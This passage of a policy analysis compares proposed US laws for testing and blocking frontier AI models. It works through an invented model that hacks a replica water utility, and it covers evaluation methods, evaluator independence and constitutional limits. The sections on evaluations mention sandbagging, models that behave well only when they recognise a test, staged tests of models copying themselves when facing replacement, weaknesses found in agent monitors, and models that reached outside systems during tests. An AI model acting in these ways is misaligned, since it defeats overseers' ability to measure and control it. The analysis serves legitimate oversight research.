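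A slow regulator would delay harmless models too, as with new drugs since 1962. A developer can normally challenge a refusal in federal court, unless Congress provides another route, but the model stays off the market while the court considers the case. Even a developer that wins may only get the application sent back for a new decision, which is of little use when competitors may overtake the model within months.

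### The revised FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint project with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* lists Obernolte as the formal sponsor. He has not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

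The July version shows how such a system can work. It divides developers into three groups, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A "large" developer has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It also needs a published safety framework, an annual independent audit and a registration.
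- "Very large" developers form a third group with higher spending.

The spending test includes affiliated companies, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), so a developer could not avoid it by moving its research into a subsidiary.

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the July system. This official would set minimum requirements for the companies' safety frameworks, license the private evaluators, and write the rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest and when they lose their licences. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates this official's office in a single line of its definitions.

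Without federal safety standards, an evaluator can check whether a company has followed its own framework but has no federal standard for judging whether a release is safe enough. Suppose a framework promises extra security for any model that can help an amateur make a known biological weapon. The evaluator can check whether the model has this ability and whether the company has provided the security. The company can keep this promise and still release a model in a way that most experts would consider reckless, if its framework allows it. Minimum requirements for frameworks can force a company to address a danger, but they don't by themselves set a limit on how much danger is acceptable.

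That leaves the emergency order as the main safeguard. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the July version a "visibility bill" with "a big stick attached". According to a summary from Trahan's office, the stick consisted of emergency orders, with a hearing and court review for the developer, and a penalty of $10 million a day. Over 90 days the penalty would total $900 million, ten times the minimum in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A company that expected a new model to earn more than that might still be tempted to defy an order, but its lawyers would probably advise against doing so openly.

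### One model under three laws

An invented example illustrates the differences. Suppose Congress enacted one of the three bills on 1 July 2027. A company called Northlake finishes training a model, Heron, on 15 January 2028, using 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants its researchers to start using Heron at once and plans to release it to the public on 15 April. In tests, Heron breaks into a replica of a water utility's control system without human help in 3 of 20 attempts, which Northlake's previous model never did.

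The main duties under **SAFE** begin on 1 January 2029, so in January 2028 Northlake has no government evaluators in its offices and no federal standards to meet. The Commerce Secretary can already issue an emergency halting order, but he first has to learn about the water utility test, perhaps through a voluntary agreement between Northlake and CAISI or a report from an employee. For the full system to cover Heron, the president would have had to sign the bill by July 2026, several months before its sponsors published the text.

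If Northlake finishes Heron a year later, in January 2029, the process looks very different:

1. Government evaluators test Heron before Northlake's researchers may use it, and they discover the break-ins.
2. They compare the results with the federal safety standards. If Heron falls short, Northlake has to improve its safeguards.
3. If CAISI has required a limit on capability growth, the evaluators also check whether the jump from the previous model exceeds it.
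4. Before the public release, the evaluators test the model again with its final safeguards.
5. The Secretary can block the release if Heron still seems unacceptably dangerous. If he does nothing and Heron meets the standards, Northlake can release it.
6. If a released Heron later breaks into a real utility on its own initiative, Northlake is liable for the damage.

**MONITOR.** This example assumes that the licensing system is running by January 2028. Northlake has an independent verification organisation test Heron, and the results go to the regulator. The regulator can approve the release, refuse it, or presumably ask for better safeguards first. If the regulator has not decided by 15 April, Northlake must wait. Its researchers could probably use Heron in the meantime, since the licence that Hashim and colleagues describe concerns release. They might then spend months using Heron to help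 design its successor before the regulator decides whether to allow Heron's release.

**FRONTIER.** Assume again that the duties have begun, and that the revised bill works much like the July version. A licensed evaluator examines Northlake's safety framework and Heron itself. If the framework requires strong safeguards for a model with Heron's hacking ability, the evaluator checks that Northlake has them. No federal standard forbids the release. The Under Secretary has to decide whether the findings justify an emergency order, and Northlake can demand a hearing and go to court. If the Under Secretary does not act by 15 April, Heron goes on sale.

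The outcome under FRONTIER could depend on when Heron is evaluated. The July version required large developers to have an annual audit, which might take place in October 2027, while Heron was still in training, and again in October 2028, six months after it went on sale. An emergency order would still be possible in April 2028, but it might have no outside findings to support it.

### Which bills pass the four-part test

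All three bills meet condition (a), since they bind developers, and condition (b), since someone other than the developer does the testing. The table also includes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for comparison.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal | SAFE | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Energy Department | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
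| **What a model must satisfy** | Nothing, if the developer cooperates | Government safety standards | The conditions for federal approval | No binding federal standard |
| **Who can stop it** | No one, if the developer cooperates | Commerce Secretary | New Commerce regulator | Commerce Department |
| **If officials do nothing** | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead if the model meets the standards | No release | Release goes ahead |
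| **Reading satisfied** | Neither | Broad only | Strict and broad | Broad only, if evaluation comes before release |

MONITOR is the only bill that satisfies the strict reading, because it is a licensing law. SAFE comes fairly close, since a developer couldn't sell a model until it had met government standards and government evaluators had assessed it. But no official would have to approve the model, so one who is overworked or reluctant to take responsibility could let it through by doing nothing.

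FRONTIER satisfies the broad reading if the revised bill ties an outside evaluation to each release, but it fails condition (c) and satisfies neither reading if it keeps the July version's annual schedule. A one-sentence amendment could change whether it qualifies, and such sentences often change late in negotiations.

A bill can meet the four conditions and still be weak in other ways. For example, the conditions do not require testing before internal use, which Hashim and colleagues mention only for SAFE. Someone who worries mainly about models speeding up AI research inside the companies might therefore prefer SAFE to MONITOR, even though SAFE satisfies only the broad reading.

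### Would a compute threshold cover the best models?

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the July version of FRONTIER both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A bill that relies on this threshold could therefore miss frontier models. Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

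A testing law with this threshold could therefore miss most of the new models from one of the three or four leading companies. The problem is likely to grow. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train in January 2026, well above the threshold, could be matched in January 2028 by one that took only 4 × 10^25, well below it.

Whether a law covers a model also depends on which operations it counts. The July version of FRONTIER adds the operations in the original training run to those in any later "substantial modification", a term the Under Secretary would have to define. Suppose Northlake had trained Heron more efficiently, with 7 × 10^25 operations in the first run and another 4 × 10^25 in later training to make it work as an agent. The law would cover Heron, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, only if the later training counted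 as a substantial modification. Under the July wording, Northlake could also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers (distillation) without counting the operations used to train the larger model.

Kaplan's figures are less of a problem for rules that apply to companies. Under the July version, one large training run is enough to make a company a frontier developer, which must then produce transparency and incident reports. If only "most" Claude models fall below the threshold, some may exceed it, so Anthropic might well qualify. An annual audit of the company could then cover all its work. But a test before release applies to a particular model, so the threshold has to cover that model.

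Congress could fix this by requiring tests of every leading model from a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI, or by letting the regulator lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for new definitions, but they would take effect only if Congress approved them by joint resolution, which is hardly faster than passing a new law. Spending is probably a better basis than compute because it is harder to cut tenfold with a clever algorithm, and company accounts already record it.

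Hashim and colleagues give no thresholds for the three current bills, but any threshold the sponsors choose will have the same problem. Even with a poor threshold, a law that covered the leading developers and a few of their largest models would still count for the question of whether one passes before 2030, though it could leave many of the year's most capable models untested.

### How dangerous a model must be

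In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

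The standard includes numbers, but the draft's most restrictive word may be "imminent". A model that teaches people to make a pathogen could lead to an attack two years after its release, once somebody has bought the equipment and learned to use it, so the attack would not be imminent on the day of release. The standard also gives no probability, so a judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, which most people would consider a serious risk, is "foreseeable".

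Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. The companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. To stop the company, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings, as Hashim explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

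The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a block would cause to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

In Heron's case, government lawyers would argue that a model able to break into a water utility could poison a town. Northlake would answer that a replica is easier to attack than a real utility, that its safeguards stop most hacking requests, and that the government could not name anyone who was planning an attack. A judge with no technical staff would have to choose between these arguments. Under SAFE, the same evidence would go to the Commerce Secretary, who could block Heron because it seemed unacceptably dangerous and leave Northlake to challenge the decision.

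Making the government go to court is reasonable. American antitrust agencies have to do so to stop a merger that the companies won't abandon, and they still prevent some mergers. A judge would also have asked for reasons before Anthropic lost two products for nearly three weeks in June because of a letter from the same department. But Anthropic's draft would also require the government to show that a model is about to kill 50 people, a very high bar that antitrust agencies don't face. Merging companies must also normally notify those agencies and wait before completing a large deal, and the draft has no comparable wait.

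Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim still finds the draft better than the July version of FRONTIER on the security of AI companies, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic told critics it would revise part of the draft, but the promised correction mainly concerned the draft's treatment of state law.

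The October draft would fail the four-part test even if a federal court counts as a federal body. Its evaluations are periodic, so it would not require one before a particular release. A bad result from the evaluators would also not be grounds for a block by itself, because Commerce would have to build a separate case.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called instead for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

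The waiting period would apply to internal use and would not change the date of public release. Northlake finished Heron on 15 January 2028, so its researchers could not use the model to develop a successor until some time between 15 March and 14 April. Evaluators could examine it in the meantime. SAFE's growth limits have a similar purpose, but CAISI could adapt them to each company, while a fixed wait is simpler to write into law and much easier to check. However, like the 30-day window in the June executive order, the wait would end regardless of what the evaluators had found.

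Amodei's plan is closer to SAFE than to the October draft, especially in placing evaluators inside companies. A law based on it would satisfy condition (d) only if officials could stop a finished model as well as risky training. Stopping risky training can prevent some dangerous models from being created, but Northlake's testers discovered what Heron could do only after training ended.

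## Who would run the evaluations and what they can show

A regulator that blocks a model has to justify the decision, and most of its evidence would come from evaluations. Testers can measure what a model can do, try to break its safeguards, and study how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Current methods work best for measuring capabilities and worst for studying that behavior.

### Tests of dangerous capability

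A capability test gives a model a task and records how often it succeeds. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, so the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The testers had seen it misread subtle instructions, and Anthropic had given them a little extra evidence.

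Success in such a test proves more than failure does. Heron, the invented model from the previous section, broke into a replica of a water utility in 3 of 20 attempts, so it has the ability. If it had failed all 20 times, the testers could not have confidently ruled out a success rate as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). An attacker who can run the model thousands of times needs only one success. Heron might also have failed because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, or because it did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

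### Tests of safeguards

Most people can use a model only through its safeguards. A "red team" tests these safeguards by attacking them. A successful attack shows that the safeguards have a weakness, but such weaknesses are common. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where another METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group.

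If any flaw were enough to block a release, probably no model would pass, as Anthropic argued after the June directive. A regulator would need to measure how hard a model's safeguards are to break, for example in hours of expert work, and how much dangerous help an attacker gets after breaking them.

A red team can also fail to notice that the company has switched off a safeguard in a system the team doesn't test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a lapse, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Testers who tried only the public product would have had no reason to suspect it.

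### Evidence about the model's own conduct

Some of the most serious worries are about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Testers look for it by staging situations. For example, they might tell a model that its developer is about to replace it, leave it a way to copy itself to another computer, and watch what it does.

Models often recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it knows it is being watched, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR disagreed with the company mainly about this "evaluation awareness". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,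 adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

Records of what models have done avoid part of this problem, but there are very many of them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The company had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

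Without METR's involvement, the fourth incident might have stayed hidden longer. The incidents also show that testing is itself risky, since all four happened during evaluations built by the same outside partner.

### Government staff at CAISI

CAISI has testing agreements with at least five developers, but recent figures for its staff and budget are hard to find. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

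The SAFE AI Act would require far more people, because it puts government evaluators inside the companies. A team of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would mean 36 evaluators. They would cost $10.8 million a year, assuming $300,000 per person including overheads, which is more than the 2024 allocation. Congress could easily afford this, but hiring would be harder, since evaluators can earn much more at the companies they would be testing.

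The centre also lacked a permanent leader in November, according to ABC News. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had relayed a report that Chris Fall would be the next director.

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and no developer pays them. But they answer to politicians, and an administration that wants American companies to win may not welcome a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists also criticises the June executive order for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessing and that agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money.

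### Private evaluators and who pays them

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on private evaluators, and the accord's signatories have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December. A large commercial market may be forming. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Together they would invest an average of at least $400 million a year, 40 times CAISI's allocation for 2024.

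Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Accenture could survive losing one client, but its evaluation team might not. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would not gain from a finding that takes a leading model off the market.

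Financial auditing has the same weakness. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron while it audited the company's accounts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let companies pay their auditors, but it created a board to inspect audit firms and barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI evaluators have no such board, though the licensing of evaluators in the July version of FRONTIER would provide some of the same oversight.

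METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR still depends on developers, because it cannot do most of this work without that access.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, and can observe a model during training and question the people who decide how to use it. An ordinary test before release gives the evaluator much less access. For Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, METR had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

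Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ mainly in who controls what is published.

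| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| METR inside Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

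A company without a veto can still redact much of an evaluator's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts protected information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to tell readers that its findings depended on the missing material, but outsiders still have to take those findings largely on trust.

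OpenAI's right to request delays could matter more for a blocking decision, because even an excellent report can't stop a model's release if it arrives a month afterward.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for that role. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

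Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. The supervisor's powers are backed by law, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The charge that METR depends on Anthropic is weaker, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. In May, for example, METR found that an Anthropic risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the report's evidence did not establish its conclusion. A statute could give evaluators the authority they lack by requiring companies to grant them access and forbidding companies to dismiss them.

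### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report covers its models up to 15 July 2026, including an internal model that it does not plan to release. Anthropic argues in one section that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, whereas in February it called the risk very low. It thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they have such faults, it expects monitoring and other controls to prevent at least some of the harm.

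Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It predates METR's embedded access and relies solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

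This doubt is serious, even though the reviewers agreed with the rating. A company that applied the same methods to a more capable model with a hidden fault might produce a very similar report and again call the risk low. The limited capabilities that reassured the reviewers will not last, since developers are working hard to make models more capable.

METR had much better access when it reviewed the report's section on automated research in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a law had blocked the release of models that crossed that threshold, officials would have had to choose between two interpretations of largely the same data.

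### What a test result means: an invented example

Even a good test produces many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

1. 50 are dangerous (5% of 1,000) and 950 are safe.
2. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models (80% of 50) and misses 10.
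3. It also flags 95 of the safe models (10% of 950) and clears 855.
4. In total it flags 135 models, of which 40 are dangerous: 40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%.
5. It clears 865 models, of which 10 are dangerous: 10 ÷ 865 ≈ 1%.

So about 70% of the flagged models are safe, but it may still make sense to block them all. Blocking the 135 models prevents 40 dangerous releases and delays 95 harmless ones, so it does more good than harm if a dangerous release causes more than about 2.4 times as much damage as a needless delay (95 ÷ 40). The damage from a model that might help start an epidemic would easily exceed that.

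False alarms are the main drawback of a licensing law. The regulator can keep all 135 flagged models off the market until their developers prove the test wrong, including the 95 that were flagged by mistake. The 10 models the test missed go on sale with the government's approval.

If the law relies on emergency orders instead, flagged models go on sale unless officials act in time and can defend their decision. The main harm then comes from dangerous models that are released. If officials act on only half of the flags, chosen more or less at random, 30 dangerous models reach the public instead of 10, and about 47 fewer safe models are delayed.

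A second test would make the flags more convincing. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models that the first test flagged, but only about 10 of the 95 safe ones. About 77% of the models that fail both tests would be dangerous, which would be much stronger evidence in court. But if a block required failing both tests, 18 of the original 50 dangerous models would not be blocked. The independence assumption is also optimistic for misalignment, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

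The assumption that 5% of models are dangerous matters as much as the quality of the test, and nobody knows the real share. If only 1% were dangerous, the first test would flag 8 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. A developer's lawyers would surely argue that the share is low.

### Defending a block in court

The burden of proof could decide many cases. In the October review, for example, METR thought the risk was low but could not confidently rule out misalignment. Evidence like this would not be enough whether the developer had to prove that its model was safe or the government had to prove that it was dangerous.

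A regulator would therefore do best to base a block on a capability that testers have demonstrated and safeguards they have broken. Government lawyers could show a judge that the model broke into the replica and that a red team got it to do so through the public product in, say, six hours. The developer could dispute how much harm would follow, but its own experts could repeat the test and would probably get a similar result. A block based on suspected misalignment would be much harder to defend, because experts might disagree about what the model's behaviour means.

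The regulator should also publish its thresholds before it tests a model. Otherwise the developer will claim that officials chose the standard after seeing the results.

A court could hardly uphold a block on a model's release if the company had redacted the most informative evidence before the regulator received it. The statute would therefore have to give officials the full record and let judges read the confidential parts in private. It would also have to say how far officials may rely on a private evaluator's judgement, which raises constitutional questions.

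### Is the science good enough for a veto?

Many experts doubt how much evaluations can show. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims. Most of those claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence first and to publish as much of it as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science and the field's independence.

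If the tests are this weak, an official could veto a release on a hunch and cite a technical report in support. Officials could then block a company they dislike and approve one with friends in the White House, and a judge might not be able to distinguish those decisions from ones based on safety. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a general dilemma in which rules that come too early may entrench bad policies, while rules that come too late leave people exposed to serious risks. It favours laws like California's, which first require companies to produce evidence.

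The usual reply is that other regulators also decide under great uncertainty. A drug trial with 3,000 patients cannot rule out a fatal side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, because there is about a 5% chance that no case would appear. The Food and Drug Administration still approves the drug and monitors it for side effects afterward. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors partly on the calculated probability of accidents that have never happened.

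The comparison is limited because a drug does not behave differently when it is in a trial, as an AI model might. Regulators have faced this problem with cars. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring it on the road, and regulators then used road tests more. The equivalent for AI would be to study records of ordinary use, which requires the access that embedded evaluators have.

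The reply is convincing for dangerous capabilities, where testers can already show a judge what a model did, but much less so for misalignment, which nobody can yet measure reliably. Congress could limit the blocking power to demonstrated dangerous capabilities at first and widen it as methods for measuring misalignment improve.

The science of evaluation might also mature more slowly than advocates of waiting expect, because developers have little reason to pay for evidence that no law requires. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration its power over new medicines in 1938, ten years before British researchers published the streptomycin study that is often considered the first modern randomised drug trial. Drug companies began to run such trials routinely only after the 1962 amendments required proof that drugs worked.

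## Constitutional and administrative-law limits

A developer whose model the government has blocked can challenge the evidence or argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. Its best constitutional argument is that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether computer code or an AI model is speech, so both sides would rely on earlier cases about encryption, film censorship and TikTok. Judging by those cases, a carefully written blocking law would probably survive, though full licensing carries more legal risk than an emergency order.

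### Whether a model is speech

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required an export licence to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with him because cryptographers exchange ideas in source code, the text that programmers write. The panel did not extend this reasoning to object code, the version that a machine runs. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide it again, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

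In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The decision is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

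A model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers that no one can read. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares them to object code and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against protecting weights. A commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues instead that language models are models of expression and have a claim to the strongest protection, although lawmakers could still regulate them.

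Illegibility alone can't settle the matter, because banning a music file would ban the song even though nobody can read the file's digits. The developer's better argument is therefore about the model's output. People use chatbots to write essays and read the answers to their questions, and the Supreme Court has long protected readers as well as speakers. In 1965 it struck down a law that let Americans receive foreign communist propaganda by mail only if they asked the post office for it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, without giving the model any rights of its own.

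Recent rulings have been cautious about treating software and its output as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Third Circuit considered computer files for 3D-printing guns in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026). According to the ruling, as quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026), the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". A company that sues must give facts showing that people use its code to communicate ideas, and the gun-file publisher had not done so.

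The publisher and its co-plaintiff appealed to the Supreme Court in August, asking it to decide whether communicative code gets protection automatically or only with further signs of expression (Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation, 2026). A ruling in their favour would help AI developers, but developers could probably meet the Third Circuit's test anyway, since it is easy to show that people use language models to express ideas.

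### Whether a licence is a prior restraint

If a court treats a model as speech, a law that forbids its release without approval looks like a prior restraint, a ban on expression before publication. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional. The Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

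A licensing system is a milder kind of prior restraint because it bans nothing outright and a speaker may get permission. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman, who managed a theatre in Baltimore, showed one without doing so. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out what a censorship system must include:

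- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is harmless.
- Within a short, fixed period the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Other cases add that officials need clear standards, because otherwise they could refuse a licence to anyone they disliked.

These safeguards are a serious problem for a law like the MONITOR Act if it sets no limit on how long a developer must wait for the regulator's decision. Congress could add a deadline, but it would have to say what happens when the regulator misses it. The law would no longer meet the strict reading of the four-part test if the model could then be released automatically, but it would still do so if a judge could instead order the regulator to decide within a week. The court order therefore better suits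 a sponsor who wants true licensing, although the delay would give the developer's lawyers more to object to.

The First Amendment's procedural safeguards for licensing speech may not apply in full. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without providing those safeguards, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. Much therefore depends on whether a law blocking a model's release is based on the content of the model's output or on what the model can do.

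### A lower standard for rules about dangerous function

A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message is "content-based" and faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

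In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, whatever those users said in their videos. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgement on national security.

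Congress had also worried that China might secretly manipulate which videos people saw, which is a reason that concerns content. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law to protect user data alone, so the second reason did not matter. Likewise, an AI law is less likely to be struck down over one sponsor's stray complaint about a chatbot's politics if the text and hearings establish that Congress wanted to prevent cyberattacks and epidemics.

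But TikTok had a foreign owner, and it could keep operating under a new one. Northlake, the invented developer of the Heron model, is American, so a change of owner would not help it. The Court also warned that its analysis was narrow. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is in some ways a closer match, although it came from the Second Circuit rather than the Supreme Court. A hacker magazine had published a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did when run.

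The same reasoning works well for Heron. Breaking into a replica of a water utility is an action, not an opinion, so a rule that blocks models with this ability regulates hacking and should get intermediate scrutiny. The argument is harder to make for biological weapons, because the test would probably consist of questions about pathogens and the danger lies in the model's written answers. A judge could well conclude that the rule targets speech on a particular topic.

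Even then the government might win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching listed terrorist groups how to settle disputes peacefully. It accepted that such help could free the groups' resources for violence and did not require the government to prove that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think the case would support rules against models that help make biological weapons. They are less confident that it would support rules aimed at the risk of losing control of AI, which a judge might find too abstract.

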